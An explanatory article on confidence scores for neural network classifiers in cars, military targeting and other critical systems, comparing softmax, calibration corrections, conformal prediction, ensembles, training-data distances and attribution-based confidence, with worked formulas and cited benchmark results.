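# Confidence scores and attribution-based confidence for neural networks in vehicles, military systems and other critical uses

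## What a confidence score measures and why critical systems need one

A confidence score is a number that accompanies one output of a neural network and should be higher when that output is more likely to be right. A neural network is a program that learns a task, such as naming the object in a picture, from examples. It returns an answer for every input, including those it handles badly. Some confidence scores come directly from the network's output values, while others require extra steps, such as checking whether the answer stays the same when the input changes slightly. The scores matter most in vehicles, weapons and medical devices, where a person or another program acts on the answer, sometimes within a second.

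Suppose a car's camera network labels the shape ahead "road sign". The car can carry on if the label is right, but it should brake if the shape is really a stationary van. Planning software that receives only the label has to act as though the network were always right. A confidence score lets the software act on the label only when the score reaches a threshold, and otherwise slow down or ask the driver to take over.

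Mistakes of this general kind do cause collisions. On 14 May 2025, a Rivian R1S was in stop-and-go traffic with Highway Assist on, a feature that steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. The software made a misclassification, the driver did not brake either, and the car hit the vehicle in front at 6 mph, according to the report Rivian filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V585*, 2025). Nobody was hurt, and the recall covered 24,214 vehicles. Rivian did not identify the sensor or give a confidence value in the filing, so it is unclear whether a threshold would have helped. In another filing, Avride, a developer of self-driving software, did mention confidence, though in manoeuvres rather than labels. It attributed unsafe sideways movements of its test vehicles to inaccurate manoeuvres made "with high confidence" (NHTSA, *Part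 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059*, 2026).

Average accuracy is a poor substitute for a score on each output, because accuracy varies with conditions. The Pentagon's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System, identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time overall but less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. A confidence score can also stay high when accuracy drops. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force program that first received images of a single missile from an oblique angle, and then images of several missiles taken by a different sensor from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time on the new images, but its confidence was 90%, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

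### Logits and the softmax

An image classifier computes one raw number, called a logit, for each label it knows, and picks the label with the largest logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive values that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2)) + … + exp(z(n))]

Here z(k) is the logit for label k, and n is the number of labels. With three labels and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax values are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of them, the maximum softmax probability, is the simplest confidence score for a classifier because the network has already computed it.

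The values add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula doesn't guarantee that a label with a value of 0.67 is right 67% of the time. Doubling the three logits leaves the chosen label the same but raises the top value to 0.87. Only a test on pictures with known answers can show which value is closer to how often the network is right. Temperature scaling, a common correction, uses such pictures to choose a constant by which to divide the logits. The softmax also sets aside no share for "none of these", so it divides the whole of 1 among the network's labels whatever the picture contains.

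Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, measured how misleading the top softmax value can be as a confidence score. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the value averaged 91%. On real digits that the network got wrong, it averaged 86%. Wrong answers still tended to have lower values than right ones, so the values were useful for ranking outputs even where they were far off as probabilities.

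### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated when it matches observed accuracy, so that about 80% of the outputs scored 0.8 are right. Researchers usually summarize calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort outputs into bins by score, measure the gap between average score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. It reflects both calibration and how well the scores separate right outputs from wrong ones.

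Calibration describes groups of outputs, but a car has to decide about one output at a time. For that, it matters whether right outputs score higher than wrong ones. The standard measure of this is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, if three right outputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and one wrong output scores 0.6, the right output has the higher score in two of the three pairs of a right and a wrong output, so the AUROC is 2/3.

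If all four scores were 0.75, the network's average accuracy on these outputs, they would be perfectly calibrated, because three of the four outputs are right. They would also be useless for choosing among the outputs. Every pair would be tied, and a tie counts as half, as *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) explains, so the AUROC would fall to 0.5. Scores can also separate right from wrong outputs perfectly but be badly calibrated. Scores of 0.99 for the three right outputs and 0.98 for the wrong one give an AUROC of 1, although 0.98 is far too high for a wrong output.

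Well-calibrated scores that rank poorly also occur in practice. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tested detectors of time-related conflicts in the knowledge of language models and found a calibration error below 0.02 but an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.66. The detectors had in effect learned how rare the conflicts were, but little about where they occurred. Weak ranking makes it hard to filter out errors without losing valid answers. In a scenario from *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a language model has a well-calibrated score and an error rate of 25%. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding low-scored answers, it must also withhold more than half of its valid ones.

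### Errors, unfamiliar inputs and attacks

A "bad case" in the AUROC can be an ordinary error, an out-of-distribution input or an adversarial example. An ordinary error is a wrong answer on a familiar input, such as a van half hidden by spray when the training pictures included many vans in the rain. An out-of-distribution input is unlike the data on which the network was trained, as the overhead missile images in the Air Force test were. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose to make the network answer wrongly, either with pixel changes too faint to notice or with something as crude as a printed patch.

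A neural network can classify an unfamiliar input correctly. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown a kind of ape absent from its training pictures. The classifier may still output "ape", and a score that flags the picture as unusual would then reject a correct answer. A score that detects only unusual pictures would also miss the error when the classifier labels an ordinary bear "ape". The paper criticises research on out-of-distribution detection for testing whether a score finds outliers when the research's stated purpose is to find failures.

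*Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) tests the same scores on all three problems, using two image networks adapted to CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. The table gives AUROC values for one of the networks, the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The columns cover ordinary errors, two unfamiliar picture sets (scenes and house numbers) and two attack methods, DeepFool and projected gradient descent (PGD).

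| Score | Ordinary errors | Scenes | House numbers | DeepFool | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Distance from training data | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Feature squeezing | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

The results in the softmax row depend on the type of attack. In these tests DeepFool moved a picture just across the border between two labels, so their softmax values were close together and the top one was low. PGD moved the picture far past the border, so the top value was high and the score was barely better than guessing. The distance score compares activity inside the network with the activity that training pictures produced. It does well on unfamiliar scenes, but a hard picture of a familiar kind can lie close to the training data and still get the wrong label. Feature squeezing filters the picture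 and measures how far the output shifts, and it is the steadiest of the three here. These results can't be assumed to hold for other networks. On VGG16, an older design, the distance score's AUROC was 0.46 for ordinary errors and 0.45 for house numbers.

One response is to use two scores, each with its own threshold. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses one score to decide whether the input is familiar and another to decide whether to trust the label. This made classifiers substantially more reliable when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from the training data, but the second score added little when the pictures were similar to it. When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields on a wide range of failures, the maximum softmax probability, a simple score, performed best overall.

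### Measures at a chosen threshold

The AUROC covers all thresholds, but a working system has to pick one. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones. Capelli and colleagues applied a similar test to ordinary errors, with a threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers. On ViT-B/16, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.90, but this threshold also accepted 57% of the wrong answers, probably far more than a designer would expect from the AUROC alone.

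Two further measures describe an alarm that goes off when the score is low. Precision is the share of alarms that point to real failures. Recall is the share of real failures that set off the alarm. Precision depends on how rare failures are. If an alarm catches 90% of failures and goes off on 5% of sound outputs, and one output in a thousand is a failure, there will be more than 50 false alarms for each correct one, and precision will be below 2%. The AUROC does not change with the failure rate, so it can be high even when precision is this low.

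The F3 score combines precision (P) and recall (R) and weights recall more heavily, which suits cases where a missed failure costs more than a false alarm:

F3 = 10 × P × R / (9 × P + R)

An alarm with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.9 has an F3 score of 0.83. If the two figures are swapped, the F3 score drops to 0.52. The more common F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally, is 0.64 in both cases.

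All these measures are meant for a fixed network, but some methods change it. Retraining the network can make it less accurate, and if the extra mistakes are easy to spot, the AUROC goes up. Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve, which gets worse when the network makes more mistakes. It is the error rate among accepted outputs, averaged over all thresholds.

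### Confidence from attribution

An attribution method gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a number that estimates its contribution to one output. If a network labels a picture "yawl", a type of sailing boat, the high numbers should ideally be on the sails and hull.

In *Attribution-Based Confidence Metric For Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Jha, Raj and colleagues used feature attributions to compute a confidence score called ABC. The idea is that an answer deserves less trust if it changes when a few important features are removed. In their example, a network correctly labelled a photograph "yawl", and it kept that label when they masked the top 0.2% and then the top 4% of pixels by attribution. They then added an adversarial patch that made the network answer "banana". Masking the top pixels now changed the answer back to "yawl" on many of the altered copies, because the wrong answer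 had depended on the patch. Conformance is the share of altered copies on which the network keeps its original answer, and ABC is conformance measured on copies altered mainly at features with high attribution. The method needs only the trained network, so a buyer who never gets the training data can still use it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) included it among the confidence measures in a set of safety-argument templates for Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory.

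A correct answer can also depend on only a few pixels, as it must when a pedestrian is far away, and masking those pixels would change the label even though it was right. Experiments are needed to show how often answers that change this easily are wrong.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, provide some evidence from a simpler relative of ABC, one without attribution. They altered whole pictures in six mild ways, including slight rotation, blur and added noise, and combined conformance with a measure of how much the top softmax value moved. For ordinary errors on clean pictures, this score did worse than the maximum softmax probability in every network family they tried, and for one large group it took 8 to 15 times as much computing. They offer an explanation based on the gap between the two largest logits, which is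 already present in the original output. A label can change only if this gap is at most √2 times the size of the shift that the alteration causes in the logits. Among outputs with similar gaps, the size of the shift predicted errors with an AUROC of just 0.515.

The result reversed when Kalita and Singh attacked the pictures using PGD with very small pixel changes. Their score separated clean pictures from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for the maximum softmax probability. An AUROC below 0.5 means the attacked pictures usually had the higher softmax value. An attacker who knew about the check could get past it by also penalising unstable labels, though far fewer of those attacks changed the label.

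## Confidence from outputs, repeated models and training data

An attribution-based score takes extra computation, so it has to outperform scores that take less or that engineers already use. Some of these need only the network's logits. Others need labelled data kept out of training, several predictions for each input, or access to the training data. The usual baseline is the maximum softmax probability, which has proved hard to outperform.

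### Scores from a single output

The maximum softmax probability takes one run of the network, and so do the three other common scores in this group. The margin is the gap between the two largest logits. Entropy measures how widely the softmax values spread over the labels:

H = −[p(1) log p(1) + … + p(n) log p(n)]

The energy score skips the softmax and works on the logits:

E = −log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(n))]

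For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1, the entropy is 0.83 and the energy is −2.41. With three labels, entropy ranges from 0, when one label has probability 1, to 1.10, when all three are equally likely. High entropy and high energy both indicate low confidence, so each must be negated to serve as a confidence score.

If all three logits rise by 10, the softmax values, the margin and the entropy stay the same, but the energy falls to −12.41. The argument for the energy score is that the overall size of the logits can help show whether an input is familiar, and the softmax removes this information. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) notes that familiar inputs tend to have more negative energy. However, an answer with large logits can still be wrong. When Kalita and Singh tested four image networks on four image datasets, the average AUROC for ordinary errors was 0.876 for the maximum softmax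 probability, 0.874 for the margin, 0.870 for entropy and 0.784 for energy.

Theory helps explain why the plain softmax score does so well. If every softmax value equalled the true probability of its label, no other score could do better at choosing which outputs to accept. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, cite this result as Chow's rule. Real softmax values don't meet this condition, but if a network has learned to predict probabilities, its values may be close enough to rank its outputs well.

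The maximum softmax probability is worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs when they resemble familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to label parts of speech in Wall Street Journal articles, then tested it on other kinds of text. The score separated newspaper words from words in tweets with an AUROC of 0.80. For weblogs, whose style is closer to a newspaper's, the AUROC was 0.61, and the score averaged 93% on the weblog words. Image classifiers have the same problem. According to *BootOOD* (2025), many scores that work on an already trained network stop improving when the unfamiliar images are similar in meaning to the known categories.

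Rounding causes another failure. Once the largest logit leads the others by about 17, the common 32-bit number format rounds the top softmax value to exactly 1. Many outputs then get the same score and cannot be ranked against each other. Jaeger and colleagues found that switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC for ordinary errors from 0.86 to 0.95 for an accurate vision transformer tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Some published comparisons may therefore have understated how good the softmax score is.

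Calculating the maximum softmax probability more precisely can't restore information that it never used. ViT-B/16 describes a picture with 768 numbers, called features, just before it computes the logits, and this score reduces them to one number. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) points out that, for any given picture, small changes to the features in 767 of the 768 directions leave the score almost unchanged. Two pictures can therefore have the same score even if one has features that are very unusual for its label.

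### Corrections fitted to held-out data

An engineer can correct a network's confidence scores using held-out data, which are labelled examples that the network did not train on. These data show how often outputs with a given score are right. The engineer fits the correction once, and applying it adds almost no computation when the network runs.

Platt scaling passes a raw score s through an S-shaped curve:

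confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

The engineer chooses the constants a and b to fit the right and wrong answers in the held-out data. Platt scaling can turn any score, including an energy or a distance, into a value between 0 and 1. Jaeger and colleagues used it on several scores that have no natural range, and some became about as well calibrated as the softmax values. If a is positive, the curve always rises, so Platt scaling cannot change the order of the outputs or the AUROC.

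Temperature scaling is a one-parameter relative of Platt scaling. The constant T that divides the logits is called the temperature:

p(k) = exp(z(k)/T) / [exp(z(1)/T) + … + exp(z(n)/T)]

At a temperature T of 2, logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, so the top probability falls from about 0.87 to 0.67 and the predicted label stays the same. The usual choice of T is the value that gives the correct labels in the held-out data the highest overall probability.

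Kalita and Singh write that temperature scaling leaves the ranking of the softmax scores unchanged. That is always true with two labels, but not always with three or more. For example, a picture with logits of 5, 4 and 0 has a top score of 0.73, and one with logits of 1.5, 0 and 0 has a top score of 0.69. At a temperature of 0.5, these scores become 0.88 and 0.91, so the second picture ranks higher. The first picture has one strong rival label, while the second has two weak ones, and a low temperature shrinks the share of weak rivals more.

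Cattelan and Silva tested 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and used 5,000 held-out pictures to adjust the confidence scores. For 58 of the classifiers, a simple adjustment of the logits ranked errors clearly better than the maximum softmax probability did. The worst case was EfficientNet-V2-XL, an accurate network with a poor confidence score. Before the adjustment, no threshold brought its error rate on accepted pictures below 5%. Afterward, the error rate was 2% at a threshold that accepted 55% of the pictures. The best method subtracted the average logit from each logit, divided the results by a measure of their overall size and used the largest as the confidence score. No adjustment helped on VGG16.

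On EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva found that choosing the softmax temperature for ranking ordered outputs by reliability better than choosing it for calibration, the usual aim. They measured ranking with a version of the area under the risk-coverage curve on which 0 is ideal and 1 is random. The plain softmax score had a value of 0.44, which fell to 0.35 with the temperature chosen for calibration and to 0.20 with the one chosen for ranking. An engineer who wants to withhold doubtful outputs should therefore tune the score for ranking.

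They also found that the classifiers with the most room for improvement were usually underconfident, although earlier researchers had mostly blamed overconfidence. They suspect the underconfidence comes from training methods that reward a network for giving the right label a value such as 0.9 instead of 1. These methods are now common because they improve accuracy.

This kind of correction depends on the held-out data being similar to the data the system later receives. Temperature scaling can make calibration worse when conditions change. The ranking gains held up better, and on corrupted pictures a standard network could still accept more outputs with the tuned score than with the plain score. At the second of five levels of corruption, the network's accuracy fell from 81% to 59%. If it withheld enough outputs to restore 81% accuracy, it could accept 52% of the pictures with the plain score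 and 59% with the tuned score.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction also uses held-out data, but it returns a set of labels in place of a single number. The size of the set indicates how uncertain the output is. A set that contains only "van" is more useful to a car than one that contains both "van" and "road sign". The common version, split conformal prediction, has three steps:

1. For each of n held-out pictures, compute a score that is high when the network does badly, such as 1 minus the softmax value of the right label.
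2. Choose an acceptable miss rate α. Sort the n scores, and take as the threshold q the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new picture, return every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 held-out pictures and a miss rate of 10%, q is the 90th smallest score. If q is 0.8, the set contains every label with a softmax value of at least 0.2. For labels with softmax values of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains the first two.

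The set is guaranteed to contain the right label with a probability of at least 1 − α. The guarantee holds for any network, because a poor network produces larger sets, and it holds even with few held-out pictures. It assumes exchangeability, which means that every order in which the held-out pictures and the new picture might have arrived is equally likely. The score of the new picture's right label is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set misses the right label only if that score is in the last ten places, which has a probability of 10%.

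The guarantee requires exchangeable data, such as random draws from a single collection. It does not apply to a new picture from a snowstorm if the held-out pictures came from dry summer roads.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over all pictures and all the held-out sets that could have been drawn. Suppose that 90% of a car's pictures come from dry weather and 10% from rain. If the sets of labels contain the right label for 95% of the dry pictures but only 45% of the rainy ones, they still satisfy a 90% guarantee. The guarantee also doesn't mean that sets with a single label are right 90% of the time, although a planner would probably act on those sets.

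Kalita and Singh used the same ranking argument for a different guarantee, that a picture's label will not change if the picture is altered slightly. They applied their six mild alterations to 1,000 calibration pictures and recorded the largest shift in the logits for each one. They used these shifts to set a threshold for the margin. A new picture with a margin above the threshold is certified without being altered, and the method does not need the correct labels of the calibration pictures. The guarantee limits the probability that a picture is certified and still changes label. In 84 runs, the observed rate never exceeded the limit.

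This promise limits label changes among certified pictures as a share of all pictures. If the limit is 5% and only 10% of pictures qualify for a certificate, up to half of the certified ones could change label without breaking it. A stable label can still be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues cover both ABC and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction's guarantee is useful in a safety argument only if there is evidence that the held-out data match the conditions of use.

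### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

An engineer can also estimate confidence by collecting several predictions and checking whether they agree. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout also does this during use, so repeated runs on the same input give slightly different softmax values. A deep ensemble uses several networks that were trained separately. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), which separates real astronomical detections from false ones, uses networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. It averages their probabilities and uses the standard deviation to measure disagreement.

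Researchers often split the uncertainty in such a group of predictions into two parts. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input itself, such as a picture too blurred for anyone to read. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and more training data could reduce it. The usual formulas rely on entropy:

total uncertainty = entropy of the average prediction

aleatoric part = average entropy of the single predictions

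epistemic part = total uncertainty − aleatoric part

Suppose two networks choose between "van" and "road sign". If both give each label 0.5, the total uncertainty is 0.69, all of it aleatoric. If one gives "van" a value of 1 and the other gives "road sign" a value of 1, the average prediction and total uncertainty are the same, but the uncertainty is all epistemic because each network is certain and they disagree. The maximum of the averaged softmax values is 0.5 in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty.

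In practice, the split has been less informative than the formulas suggest. If it worked as intended, the epistemic part would be better at detecting new categories and the aleatoric part at detecting errors on familiar pictures. Jaeger and colleagues found that the aleatoric measure was generally better on familiar pictures, but the epistemic measure had no matching advantage when conditions changed. They concluded that the two types could not be told apart by their benefits. However, *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the epistemic part was far better than total uncertainty at detecting unfamiliar inputs. The split's usefulness probably depends on the network and the data, so it needs to be tested in each case.

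Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles both take a lot of computation. Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training, but Jaeger and colleagues ran the network 50 times per picture, and Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017), in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers*, report that it typically increases running time by a factor of 100. Such a slowdown is hard to accommodate in a vehicle that has to process many camera frames a second. An ensemble of five networks takes about five times the training, memory and running time of one.

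Sharing most of the network and repeating only its last layer takes less computation, but it can remove most of the variety. When Kalita and Singh used five copies of the last layer in this way, the AUROC for ordinary errors rose only from 0.851 to 0.854.

Confidence scores based on agreement between networks typically fail when networks with the same design and training data all make the same mistake, because their agreement then looks like confidence. The problem is worse with Monte Carlo dropout, because all the runs use one set of trained weights. *Beyond a Single Signal* cites an analysis that attributes this method's weaker results to the high correlation between its predictions.

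Direct comparisons have given different results. In a test on film reviews, *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) found that an ensemble of three classifiers on a shared network did best overall, while Monte Carlo dropout helped only with unfamiliar text. For networks that classify brain signals, *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) found that Monte Carlo dropout did better than every other method tested, and that the deep ensemble did not differ significantly from the plain softmax score.

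Monte Carlo dropout can also make confidence scores worse. Jaeger and colleagues tested a vision transformer on microscope images of tissue from new sources. The area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.06 with the plain softmax score and 0.30 with Monte Carlo dropout.

Part of an ensemble's benefit is that it makes fewer mistakes, and Cattelan and Silva cite evidence that it may have no special ability to measure uncertainty. Averaging can still improve the confidence score itself. Kalita and Singh averaged the softmax values for slightly shifted and mirrored copies of each picture. In 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the averaged score had an AUROC of 0.939 for ordinary errors, against 0.920 for the unaveraged score. In another group of 13 networks, both had an AUROC of 0.865, while the share of copies that kept the original label had an AUROC of only 0.742. ABC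 also measures how many copies keep the original label, but it chooses where to alter them, and that choice has to improve the score enough to match softmax.

### Distances from the training data

The remaining scores compare a new input with the training data. They usually compare features from one of the network's last layers (an embedding) rather than raw pixels, because two pictures of the same van can differ in almost every pixel. The comparison requires stored training features or a summary of them, so a buyer who receives only the finished network cannot use these scores.

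Jiang and colleagues' trust score divides the distance from an input to the nearest training example of any label other than the predicted one by the distance to the nearest example of the predicted label. If the nearest "van" is at a distance of 2 and the nearest example of anything else is at 6, an output of "van" has a trust score of 3. A score below 1 means that another label is closer. *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (Wong, Wang and Hryniowski, 2020) criticises the method for having to compute a large number of distances.

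Mandelbaum and Weinshall proposed a related score based on the k nearest training examples. Each neighbour has a weight of exp(−d), where d is its distance from the new input:

confidence = total weight of neighbours with the predicted label / total weight of all k neighbours

With two "van" neighbours at a distance of 1 and a "road sign" neighbour at a distance of 2, the score for "van" is 0.84. In their tests, the score did better than Monte Carlo dropout and took less computing. They could discard 95% of the stored training examples without losing performance, and they estimated that searching a million examples would take less computing than running a fairly small modern network once. To get the best results, however, they had to train the network differently, so that pictures with the same label had similar features.

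One weakness of the formula is that an input unlike anything in the training data can get a high score. The score measures whether the neighbours agree, and only the differences between their distances matter. If the three distances were 11, 11 and 12, the score would still be 0.84.

Neighbour scores also need calibration. Karpusha, Yun and Fehervari (2020), in *Calibrated neighborhood aware confidence measure for deep metric learning*, compared two scores, the plain share of neighbours that have the predicted label and a share weighted using squared distances and a tuned temperature. On photographs of car models, the expected calibration error was 10.0% for the plain share and 1.5% for the weighted one.

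To measure unfamiliarity directly, one can use the distance to the k-th nearest training example. A long distance means that the training data are sparse in that region, so this is a simple estimate of embedding density. The Mahalanobis distance avoids storing individual examples. For each label it fits a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution to the training features, and then measures how far the new features f are from the centre μ(c) of each label c:

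distance² = (f − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ(c))

The matrix Σ describes how widely the features spread in each direction, usually for all labels together. A gap of 4 counts as 2 in a direction where the typical spread is 2, and as 8 where the spread is 0.5. The confidence score is minus the squared distance to the nearest centre. Scoring an input takes little computation, since it requires one distance per label.

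The Gaussian shape is an assumption, and Shin and Kim found that it fits some networks much better than others. In ViT-B/16, the part of the features they examined was close to Gaussian for each label, but in other networks extreme values were far more common. Using one shared Σ for all labels can also be wrong, because features vary more within some labels than within others.

*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that distance scores and output scores both get worse when all the training images come from one domain, such as medical scans, remote sensing or factory inspection. Standard tests don't reveal this because they use varied everyday photographs. A military network trained only on overhead images would have the same problem.

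### Does anything beat the softmax score?

No method in the large comparisons consistently beats the maximum softmax probability on both ordinary errors and unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues found this across a wide range of failures, and the results for their vision transformer show why. The table gives the average error rate among accepted outputs, in per cent, for a network trained on CIFAR-100, so lower is better. The last three columns include pictures from other collections, and accepting any of these counts as a failure.

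| Score | Familiar pictures | New subtypes of known categories | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.4 | 7.0 | 23.8 | 45.6 | 25.5 |
| Entropy | 1.4 | 7.0 | 23.6 | 45.5 | 25.4 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, averaged softmax | 1.4 | 7.6 | 24.0 | 49.0 | 23.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2.1 | 15.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 | 22.2 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the four on two of the three foreign collections. But on new subtypes of known categories, like the unfamiliar kind of ape in the earlier example, its error rate was more than twice that of the softmax score.

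Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found a similar trade-off in a much larger set of networks. They trained or collected 56 versions of one network design that differed only in the training method, and tested 21 scores on eight sets of unfamiliar pictures. For ordinary errors, the AUROC was 0.85 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.63 for the nearest-neighbour distance. GRAM, which compares patterns of activity in many layers with those from the training data, had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

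The ranking changed for unfamiliar pictures. The softmax score separated them from correctly labelled familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.91, but from wrongly labelled familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.68. For GRAM, the AUROC was 0.90 in both cases. The softmax score varies with how hard a picture is to classify, so it doesn't reliably distinguish hard familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. A system needs more than the softmax score if it should respond differently to the two, perhaps by requesting another view of a hard familiar picture and handing over control for an unfamiliar one.

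The best score also depended on how the network was trained. The combination of training method and score accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone. Several of the scores that did best on average worked best with the standard training method, which their inventors had probably used for development, and worse with others. Training methods that raised accuracy above the standard level of 76% tended to make unfamiliar pictures slightly harder to detect. A new score, including an attribution-based one, may therefore do well on one network and badly on another.

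Combining confidence scores doesn't always help. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested error detection on CIFAR-10 and found an AUROC of 0.923 for the maximum softmax probability and 0.822 for a feature distance. Combining softmax, entropy and distance gave 0.881, so adding the distance made the result worse. This was a single run on one network.

Shin and Kim's explanation is that most distance scores measure how clearly an input belongs to one label and not another, which the softmax value already reflects. They removed the 512 directions in which the training features vary most and used the remaining directions to measure distances to training examples of the predicted label. Their score, CANARY, combines this distance with the maximum softmax probability, which has 70% to 95% of the weight. They compared it with 19 other scores on distorted photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures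 of known categories. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting errors in three of their networks.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Trust score | 0.826 | 0.836 | 0.807 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
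| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The Mahalanobis distance was usable on two of the networks and worse than guessing on the third. CANARY comes closest to consistently improving on the softmax score. Across five networks and 77 kinds of changed picture, its AUROC was at least as high as the softmax score's in 379 of 385 cases, and at most 0.0002 lower in the other six. It added about 50 microseconds of running time per picture on a desktop graphics card.

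The gains were small, however. They were largest where the softmax score was weakest, and on ViT-B/16 the difference was 0.001. On CIFAR-100, a different distance score did better on average. The tests covered only errors on known categories, so they don't show how well CANARY detects inputs from new categories. By design, it can't detect a wrong answer when the input's features are typical of the wrong label. Shin and Kim leave adversarial examples to future work.

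## How attribution methods assign importance and where they mislead

An attribution method estimates which parts of the input a network's answer depends on. None of the confidence scores compared so far uses this information, but ABC uses it to choose which pixels to alter. Bad attributions would therefore lead ABC to alter the wrong pixels.

### Gradients and saturation

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For a feature x(i), such as the brightness of one pixel, it is the slope of the network's output F for one label:

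gradient(i) = ∂F/∂x(i)

A pixel's slope is the rate at which the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter. One backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all pixels, so gradients are quick to compute.

A slope measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributed. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts future capital from two investments, C = 1.05 × x(1) + 10 × x(2). The slopes are 1.05 and 10 whatever the amounts. But if someone puts 100,000 into the first investment and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 and the second 10,000. The method called gradient × input calculates these contributions by multiplying each slope by its feature's value.

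Both methods can fail in a neural network because the slope changes from point to point. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a function of one input:

F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so both methods assign the input zero importance, even though raising it from 0 to 2 took the output from 0 to 1. This problem is called saturation. A very confident classifier has it too, because a softmax value of 0.999 hardly changes when any one pixel changes slightly.

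### Integrated gradients and completeness

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by averaging the slope along the straight path from a baseline input b to the actual input x. It then multiplies the average by the distance between the feature's two values:

IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × average of ∂F/∂x(i) at the points b + α(x − b), for α from 0 to 1

With an all-black baseline image, the path is a series of copies of the picture that brighten from black to the original. In the example above, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance from the baseline is 2, so the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

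That is also the amount by which the output rose. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness:

IG(1) + IG(2) + … + IG(n) = F(x) − F(b)

If a network gives "van" a value of 0.90 for a picture and 0.02 for the black image, the attributions of all the pixels add up to 0.88. Some attributions may be negative, meaning those pixels counted against "van".

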